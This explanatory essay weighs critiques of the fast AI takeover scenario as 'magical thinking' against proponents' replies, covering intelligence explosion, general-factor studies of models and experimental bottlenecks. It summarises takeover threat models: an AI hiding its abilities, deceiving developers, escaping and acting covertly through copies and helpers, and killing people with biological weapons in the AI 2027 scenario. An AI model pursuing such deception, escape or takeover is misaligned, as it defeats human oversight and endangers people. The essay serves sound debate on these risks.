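# Critiques of fast AI takeover as magical thinking, and the replies

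## What does the fast takeover scenario claim, and why do critics call it magic?

In the fast takeover scenario, one AI improves itself very quickly, overtakes everyone else and then seizes control of the world from humanity in a decisive move. Its proponents, who think it plausible enough to plan for, include the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its critics include economists, roboticists, psychologists and machine learning researchers. They disagree with one another about a good deal, but many complain that the scenario treats intelligence as a magic wand.

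### The three steps

The scenario begins when an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version is even better at the research, so each improvement speeds up the next. Writers on the subject call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion and expect it to end in a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Yudkowsky argued for such a loop in a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He compared it to reinvesting the returns on a bond in more bonds. He thought the loop should either stop, because improvements no longer yield further improvements, or accelerate rapidly. He considered a moderate pace unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

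Next, one system gets far ahead. The loop runs inside a single project and its gains stay there, so the system's lead over other AIs, companies and governments keeps growing. Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as a position of superiority that allows an agent to achieve complete world domination. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

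Last comes the decisive strike, in which the AI uses its lead to disable or destroy human opposition.

Each of these steps could happen without the others. Several laboratories could go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time, leaving no single leader. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that slower progress could still produce one. An AI could also do catastrophic harm without a decisive advantage, for instance in an attack that destroyed both its opponents and itself. Whether it would want to attack is a separate question. Yudkowsky told Hanson that a mind more powerful than all others could be quite friendly if it had the right goals. The charge of magic is mostly about an AI's capabilities rather than its motives.

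### Sudden versions and patient ones

The first and oldest step in the scenario comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in an essay on the singularity. Good's argument does not include a race between rivals or a strike.

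Yudkowsky added that the intelligence explosion would be fast and local, happening in one system rather than across the economy. He called this "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, opens with his definition of it as an increase in capability on a scale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacturing with control over individual molecules. Much of the ridicule is aimed at this sudden version. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), recalls its typical form, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Many AI safety researchers no longer believe it will happen this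 way.

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), brought the argument to a wide public. He compared humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He took seriously takeoffs lasting only hours or days, but his takeover scenario also has a stage of covert preparation, in which the AI hides its abilities and plans until it is strong enough to act in the open. A critic, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, gave a useful breakdown of the argument in a talk on his website, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). It needs six premises, he said:

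- thinking minds exist;
- the brain is ordinary matter;
- many kinds of mind are possible, including some far above ours;
- computers can still become much smaller and faster;
- an artificial mind would work, and redesign itself, at the speed of electronics;
- whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

The first premise is a plain observation, and Cegłowski thought most people would easily accept the second. The last two premises make the scenario fast.

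Two works from 2025 moved further from the overnight coup. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-writers released in April, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company automates its AI research during 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. Its leaders have seen signs that the system is deceiving them, but they continue because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The AI then behaves well for years. It wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and oversees the construction of a robot economy. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. The AI in their central story escapes from its developer and, while it still needs people, works in secret through copies of itself and human helpers. They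 offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast.

"Fast" covers rather different claims. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the whole process might take weeks. In *AI 2027*, self-improvement takes about a year and the AI strikes more than two years later, after using the time to acquire factories and robots that a week-old system would lack. An objection to the faster version may therefore not apply to the slower one. But the slower version has its own weakness, because it depends on everyone with the power to stop the AI failing, for years, to notice what it is doing or to act on what they notice.

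### Three meanings of "magic"

Critics who call the scenario magic can mean at least three things, and proponents' answers to one often leave the others untouched.

Some critics call the scenario magic because nobody has given a mechanism for it. In 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in response to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that AI might kill billions of people within a few years. He wrote that no one knows how to build a superintelligence, and that the AI companies sidestep this by supposing that their models will work out how. He called self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

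Newport's charge is not quite fair to the older literature, because Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism in 2008. He described an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors and improving itself too slowly to matter. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. He argued that even if ten thousand times the computing power made its self-improvement only ten times faster, that would still be a considerable speedup, and every later improvement would run on the additional hardware. But he had no evidence for how much faster progress would be with more computing power, and Newport's charge is stronger as a demand for that evidence.

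Other critics call the scenario magic because it puts no limits on what intelligence can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) listed "imagining magic" as the second of seven errors behind mistaken predictions about AI. He cited Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play church music and display his own annotated *Principia*. Because he would have no idea how it worked, he could not tell what its limits were. He might not guess that it needed recharging, and he might well wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

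Brooks thought people arguing about future AI were in Newton's position. When he doubted the danger, they told him he did not understand how powerful the AI would be. He replied that this was not an argument, because nobody knew how to build such a system and so nobody could know its properties or refute claims about it. He also wrote that "nothing in the Universe is without limit."

One of Brooks's examples is out of date. In 2017 he could say that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but AI systems now routinely write working software. His point about limits does not depend on that example. But proponents need only claim that the limit is well above the human level, not that there is no limit. The Idle Words talk reasonably says that there is probably some natural ceiling, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice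 as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. Nobody knows which. Brooks's warning applies to anyone who writes as if the higher figure were known to be right.

The critics' third complaint is that the scenario leaves out the time, matter and labour that any action in the world takes. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that a clever AI could order proteins from commercial laboratories without raising an alarm and use them to start building molecular machinery. Hanson answered that this supposed a "week-old box" which had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail, yet knew how to build from them a small industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world". Hanson was commenting on how much intelligence the story postulates, but his objection also implies that this intelligence has to replace suppliers, factories, skilled workers and years of failed attempts.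 Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls a similar omission "thinkism", the belief that greater intelligence alone is enough to solve problems.

A detailed story about proteins addresses the first complaint but not the third. The long wait in *AI 2027* partly accounts for the time and resources a takeover would need, but it leaves open how capable the AI can become.

### How often critics make each objection

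*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some rough numbers from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews, often two or three hours long, in which scientists and technology executives discuss AI and many other subjects. The study covers episodes 1 to 493, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared and merged the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

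This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Koçak and colleagues classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and found direct disagreement in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%). For each disagreement they looked for the root, the first premise on which the two chains differ. Causal claims accounted for 40.1% of the roots, forecasts for 25.7%, claims about current facts for 19.0% and values for 11.1%. Claims about current facts made up a larger share of all the premises, 38.6%.

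They illustrate this by comparing two guests. The machine learning researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it is impossible to control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many good AIs could recover from a failure. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead, which is an objection to the second step.

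Koçak and colleagues then grouped each side's arguments by the causal story they rely on, and found 38 such stories among the optimists. The table lists those that bear on the fast takeover scenario. The last column matches each objection to a step and is not part of their catalogue.

| Objection | Chains of reasoning | Speakers | Step it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 | Speed |
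| The scenario relies on simple models that ignore how AI and complex systems work | 3 | 2 | Speed |
| Development is gradual, and developers add controls as they go | 2 | 2 | Speed |
| Computing infrastructure takes years to build | 2 | 2 | Speed |
| Improving one part of a system creates bottlenecks elsewhere | 1 | 1 | Speed |
| Rival AIs hold one another in check | 3 | 2 | Single dominant AI |
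| Open source and competition keep capabilities nearly equal | 1 | 1 | Single dominant AI |
| AI cannot survive without human infrastructure | 1 | 1 | Decisive strike |
| AI gives little real help with biological weapons | 1 | 1 | Decisive strike |
| The Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI | 1 | 1 | Decisive strike |
| Predictions of doom rest on unknown mechanisms | 2 | 2 | All three |
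| Proponents invent a mechanism when asked for one | 1 | 1 | All three |

Most of the criticism is about speed, which has 18 chains, compared with four for the single dominant AI and three for the strike. This count overstates the case against a fast takeoff because the largest entry under speed is mainly about when superintelligence will arrive. Without that objection, eight chains about speed remain. A person can believe that superintelligence is fifty years away and still expect the last stage to take a week. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats the speed of capability gain as a separate point of dispute from whether current methods can reach general intelligence.

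The phrase "magical thinking" belongs to only one of the 38 stories, the one about simple models, which two speakers put forward. Five guests were optimistic because they thought an AI that was designed by people, rather than evolved, would have no drive to dominate. These counts are small and come from a single host's guests, and they measure how often people raise an argument, which has little to do with how good it is. The later sections therefore give the rarer objections, to the dominant AI and to the strike, as much attention as the common ones. Each section names the step of the scenario that its objection attacks, since an objection can refute one step without refuting the other two.

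## Is intelligence one quantity, and does more of it bring more power?

All three steps of the fast takeover scenario assume that intelligence is a single quantity, which an AI can have more or less of. In the intelligence explosion, a system that gets better at AI research is supposed to get better at nearly everything else too. One AI can then pull ahead of its rivals only if there is a scale on which to compare them. The decisive strike works only if a big enough lead in intelligence gives the AI control over people who resist. Some critics reply that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills with no overall amount. Others accept that one mind can be smarter than another, but deny that the smarter one will therefore get its way.

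### A bundle of skills

In 2017 Kevin Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his website, The Technium. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover and said that no evidence supported any of them. He countered with five "heresies" that he thought had more evidence to support them.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
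| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how far other materials can emulate human thinking |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

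Most of the essay depends on the first counterclaim. Kelly wrote that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, but that we have no measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but it is less capable than we are in other ways. He expected AI to develop similarly, with many new kinds of mind that exceed us in some dimensions and none that does everything better.

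He also thought an all-round superior mind was unlikely, because engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once. He expected a mind that does everything to be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs but worse at each than a specialised tool.

A blog post replying to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, concedes that no mind can solve every problem, that improvement need not be exponential, and that an AI may never think in a human way. But it argues that to be dangerous, an AI only has to beat people at the skills that help it predict and change the world. It attributes the trade-offs in human brains largely to biology. Our heads have to fit through a birth canal, our brains have to run on little energy, and much smaller neurons would start to misfire at random. Evolution also rewarded being liked by the group, which sometimes conflicts with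 reasoning well. AI engineers face fewer of these constraints and could let an AI switch between styles of thinking to suit the task.

The post also points out that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. If mental abilities competed strongly for the same resources, we would expect the opposite. This is a good reason to doubt that trade-offs cap intelligence near the human level, but it doesn't show how far above that level the cap might be.

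### Pinker's mechanism argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more theoretical version of the objection in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

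Aaronson admitted he had no definition of superintelligence, but he thought he could describe an example. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, and had them all work with thousands of copies of themselves. He argued that if the mind is a kind of computation, such a system is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build one is an engineering question.

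Pinker answered that Einstein was not a genius in many areas. He was wrong about quantum physics, and he proposed a world government to remedy the threat of war. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much with science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra element doubles the number of candidates, a searcher a thousand times faster can cover theories with only about ten more elements, since two to the tenth power is roughly a thousand.

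That arithmetic is right for a blind search, but as Aaronson replied, the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories as well as its extra speed. Pinker's other objection, that experiments would take just as long, does not depend on how the search works.

The debate continued in July 2022, after the blogger Sarah Constantin pointed out an apparent inconsistency in Pinker's position. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, or general intelligence. Pinker had long defended *g*, which raised the question of why there could not be much more of it than any human has.

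In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answered that *g* describes differences within the narrow human range and is not a mechanism. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine probably has a better sound system too, but the rating does not explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He thought "superintelligence" was like "superpower" in a Superman comic. Anyone would recognise a man who flies and sees through walls, but no advanced physiology gives a body all those abilities at once.

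Aaronson responded that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about the computer, doubting that one device would ever send messages, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have been right that each task was hard, but computers now do all of them. Aaronson added that evolution had limited the size of the human brain for reasons unrelated to thinking, so there was no reason to suppose that the brain was close to the limit of what physics allows.

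### The exchange of autumn 2026

Four years later, on 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had co-written *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates a spectator sport, and offered written arguments instead. The first, the mechanism argument, was that proponents treat intelligence as an amount of power that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever people to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker argued that any real intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

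In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligence". In that sense, he argued, OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than its GPT-3, a future GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He agreed that progress would level off eventually, but knew of no argument that it would do so just below human level.

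Alexander then went through Pinker's earlier doubts, tracing them back to GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to count the trophies on a table after someone added one. Pinker answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but GPT-4 could count them. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. By the time Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

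This record counts against Pinker's judgment of what larger models could do. It is less damaging to his theory, because in 2022 he added that avoiding the blunders would not show that a model was approaching general intelligence. But a theory that fits both outcomes doesn't help much in predicting what the next model can do. Driverless taxis fit his theory better, since they came from engineering aimed at driving, which is how he said progress would happen. Language models are harder for him to explain, because the same model can write a sonnet, debug a program and prove a theorem.

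Alexander also argued that a general factor is not unique to humans. He cited studies that found one in rats, work by Reader, Hager and Laland that found one in primates, and work by MacLean and colleagues that "extended something similar to birds". MacLean and colleagues tested many species on two self-control tasks, a narrow basis for a claim about overall intelligence. A scale for primates also doesn't show where to place Kelly's octopus. Still, the primate studies count against the idea that animal minds are too different to rank. For AI, Alexander observed that the models best at translation are also the best at sonnets and political forecasting, often without specific training in them.

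Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in an essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027*. He kept his view of intelligence. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, awards him a point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir". Pinker had already used the word "elixir" in 2022, when he also argued in detail that the general factor, *g*, is a statistical summary and that extrapolating it is pointless. Researchers have since tested whether AI systems even have such a factor.

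### What the test scores show

To look for a general factor, researchers take many models' scores on many tests and find the weighted average of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If the tests all measured the same thing, this average would account for all of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that it accounts for 79.4% among the newest models. In a same-sized table of random numbers, it would rarely account for more than about 15%.

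Other studies found the same pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests in a sample of 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and 10 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, and has the smallest sample, with 19 models and five tests. It puts the usual share for humans at 40–60%.

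Not every analysis has found a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which covered only 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were still related, as comprehension had correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two.

Scores on different tests correlate partly because the models compared were released at different times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones raises the correlation between any two tests. This may hardly matter to proponents, since they claim that later models are better at everything.

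These results weaken Kelly's argument from trade-offs. If being good at one thing made a model worse at others, the correlations would be low or negative. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for tests in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second pattern that resembles a trade-off, but it is much weaker and barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, are good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics.

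A general factor is still compatible with intelligence being a bundle. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that one will appear even if the mind consists of many unrelated components, so long as each test draws on a large share of them. If every test uses a random 70% of the components, any two tests will share many of them and their scores will correlate at about 0.7, even though Thomson's model contains no single "intelligence". Pinker could therefore accept all the numbers above and still say that they don't identify a mechanism. Ilić and Gignac raise a related doubt in their subtitle, asking whether the factor indicates general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a model has learned from its training.

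But the scenario requires only that AI companies' methods improve the important skills together, even if intelligence is not one substance, and so far they have. Alexander is right about that, but he has not shown that humans belong on the same scale, since the factor describes how models differ from one another. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, finds that models lag on judgment. So there may be no single moment when AI surpasses humans. If a takeover requires many skills, its success may depend more on the AI's weakest skill than on its average ability.

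Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes a version of the objection that requires no definition of intelligence. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test". Brock thinks nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The factor studies support a ranking of models, which is more than he allows, but a ranking has no units, so they do not support statements such as "a thousand times smarter than a human".

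### Clever beings who do not get their way

An AI that became smarter than people at nearly everything would still have to make them do what it wants, or stop them from getting in its way. Tests give little evidence of whether it could, because test questions can't resist the way people can, such as by running away or calling the police.

In the Idle Words talk, Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can predict the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but if it refuses to go in, his intelligence is no help. Einstein could use his arms, but he would have had to resort to force, and the cat might have resisted successfully. Cegłowski also recalls the Australian army's campaign against emus in 1932. The soldiers had machine guns, but the birds scattered and most of them escaped.

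These examples work best against a newly created AI with no helpers. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. Cats win individual encounters, but people decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. The authorities later paid hunters a bounty for emus, and the hunters killed far more birds than the army had. Humans got their way through money, organisation and patience. An AI would need time to acquire the equivalent, as it does in *AI 2027*.

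Critics also point out that the cleverest people do not rule the world. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how the United States used it, and Einstein's support did not bring about a world government. Among humans, power depends at least as much on ambition, allies, money and luck as on intelligence. The usual reply is that humans are all much alike in intelligence, and differences within a narrow range tell us little about a much larger gap. Aaronson has in mind an AI that would be to von Neumann as von Neumann was to the average person. Nobody has observed a gap like that between two members of one society, so the reply weakens the critics' evidence but gives no evidence that a takeover would happen.

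The political commentator Richard Hanania has argued that each further gain in intelligence is worth less than the one before. He also suggested, in an email exchange with Pinker, that long public fights over *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence that covers both species and machines.

A claim about diminishing returns also requires a unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why no existing measure provides one, because a small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Suppose that every doubling of an AI's computing power adds the same amount to its influence. Returns then diminish steeply when measured against computing power, but not at all when measured against the number of doublings. Hanania's claim is easier to assess if it is about something countable, such as the influence that an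 extra billion dollars of computing would buy.

One measure, the chance of beating an opponent, does have a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of chess ratings, where two equal steps up raise a player's chances from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The second step adds less than the first, so returns diminish. But the opponent's chances fall from 50% to 27% and then to 12%, roughly halving each time. In a conflict, then, diminishing returns for the stronger side do little to protect the weaker one. However, ratings do not carry over from one contest to another, and there is no rating for the ability to take over the world.

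### The human advantage over other animals

The best evidence that intelligence brings power is our own position among animals, which is why Bostrom's comparison with gorillas comes up so often. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) complains that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without an explanation of what would make us helpless. He says a proponent should identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

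Individual intelligence only partly explains why humans have more power than gorillas. A person alone and unarmed would lose a fight with a gorilla. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time humans were fairly rare and used stone tools. People ten thousand years ago had brains as large as ours but almost none of our power over nature. That power has grown since then because of larger populations, trade, writing and knowledge that each generation added to. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, although it defends the possibility of superintelligence, accepts that no individual starting from scratch could have achieved any of our impressive intellectual feats.

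Critics can fairly conclude that societies hold the power and that a lone genius, human or artificial, has very little. But gorillas have had as much time as humans and have accumulated almost nothing. Something about human minds, perhaps language or the ability to learn precisely from others, allowed us to accumulate more. The right kind of intelligence seems to have been necessary for our dominance, but not sufficient.

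An AI's training gives it much of what humanity has written down. Its developers can also run thousands of copies, which could divide up work and share what they learn. Such a system would resemble a society more than a single clever ape, so the example of a lone genius who cannot command a cat would no longer fit it.

On the other hand, gorillas never trained humans, inspected their brains or had the means to switch them off. People can do all of this to AI, with help from AI systems of their own. Humans also make the chips and generate the electricity that every AI runs on, and Robbins reports that Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. Our ancestors needed thousands of years to turn their advantage into control of the planet. Whether a society of AIs could do it in months depends partly on how much of what humans learned in that time came from thinking and how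 much from trying things out.

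## Can thinking replace experiments?

Developing a new technology often takes experiments. Some critics argue that a superintelligence would therefore spend most of its time waiting for results, however fast it thought. This objection challenges the speed of the scenario, and also the decisive strike if it depends on a weapon that nobody has invented yet. It does not affect the assumption of a single dominant AI, because rival AIs would have to wait for the same experiments.

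### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly gave the argument its name in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He was answering an essay from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In the essay, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves protein folding, which means working out what shape a chain of amino acids will take. It then orders proteins by mail, much as in Yudkowsky's suggestion to Hanson, and two days later it has its first nanotechnology. Kelly supposed that such an AI appeared one day in 2045 and wrote that "not much" would happen the day after.

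He reasoned as follows:

1. Hard problems, such as curing cancer or prolonging life, depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how cells age.
2. Only experiments can supply those facts. An AI that had read every scientific paper and thought hard about them all would still lack the missing data.
3. Experiments take their own time. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
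4. Simulations do not remove the delay, because researchers have to test a simulated cell against a real one, at the real cell's pace.

A faster mind would therefore have its thoughts sooner, but not its results.

Kelly's conclusion is more modest than his tone suggests. He expected AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and denied only that great discoveries would come in the same year as the AI. Someone who thinks a takeover would take three years can agree with both claims.

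The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement, adds that imagination and persistence also matter in science, and that scientists sometimes succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. The point about persistence supports the other side, because an AI would be very persistent. It does not get bored or run out of funding at the end of a three-year grant.

### The arithmetic of waiting

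Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of problem, known as Amdahl's law. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let *s* be the number of times faster an AI does the thinking. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, while the thinking shrinks to *p*/*s*. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
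|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 73% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Above a certain point, faster thinking hardly helps. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks ten million times faster than a person only doubles the project's pace.

Proponents accept this. The page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip. The shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster because choosing groceries still takes an hour.

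The two sides disagree about how much of research is thinking, and about whether the rest has to take as long as it does now. For *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior biomedical researchers how long each part of a past project had taken. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive work took up 73% of that time. If the cognitive work had taken no time, the projects would have been finished 3.7 times as fast.

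Hebenstreit and colleagues got that percentage by counting everything except carrying out the experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. Some of those 52 months were therefore spent waiting for committees and reviewers, and faster thinking could not shorten that wait. But an AI preparing a takeover in secret would avoid the wait for reviewers, because it would not submit its results to a journal.

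### Needing fewer experiments

In the formula, laboratory time is fixed. The main reply to Kelly is that a better thinker would need less of it. If the AI cuts laboratory time by a factor of *k*, the overall speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*k* + *p*/*s*). If half of research is thinking and the AI thinks a thousand times faster, then cutting laboratory time tenfold raises the overall speed-up from 2 to about 20, and cutting it a hundredfold raises the speed-up to about 180.

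*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post answering Kelly, suggests an AI might do this by running experiments faster, getting more out of each one, running many in parallel and choosing the most useful ones. The post describes a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also gives the hypothetical example of replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, but gives no evidence for this hundredfold reduction.

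There is evidence that people can overlook discoveries they already have the means to make. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with passengers came in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses more than two thousand years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells. In cases like these, what was missing seems to have been an idea. But we can recognise such cases only in hindsight, and nobody knows how many similar discoveries today's data would support.

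Another of the post's examples is weaker. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which the post cites as evidence that a clever system needs very little information. But the participants had already learned what Napoleon looked like from much better pictures, so the pixels only had to remind them.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement adds that an AI might replace a slow test with many quick, unreliable ones, or run several experiments at once and untangle the combined results by reasoning. It could also skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. All these methods use more thinking, which the AI has plenty of, to save scarce laboratory time.

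The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the final two years using better methods and equipment. The overall speedup was modest, since many able people worked on the project's bottlenecks for more than a decade and finished only about 1.15 times faster than planned. The late surge is better evidence for proponents because it shows how much new instruments can speed up the work, but those instruments weren't available for most of the project.

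Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when the design of the second depends on the result of the first. It also can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a fixed time. One researcher in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues had studied a treatment's effect after three months, which takes three months however many patients are in the study.

### How much a few observations can reveal

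Yudkowsky had made a more radical argument four months before Kelly's post, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, in a pattern that looks like a code. The changes stop after a month and a half and about four million bits. The world's scientists study the pattern for the next ten years and end up with two main theories, one of which is that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Then a second picture arrives and rules out the other theory.

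Much later, people work out that their universe is probably a simulation run by slow, rather dim beings in a larger universe. They study the beings' psychology, read their physics papers and trick one of them into mixing vials that came in the post. The mixture builds nanomachines that people control. All this takes three of the beings' days, which is half a billion years for humanity. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be in the same position relative to us as humanity is to the beings in the story.

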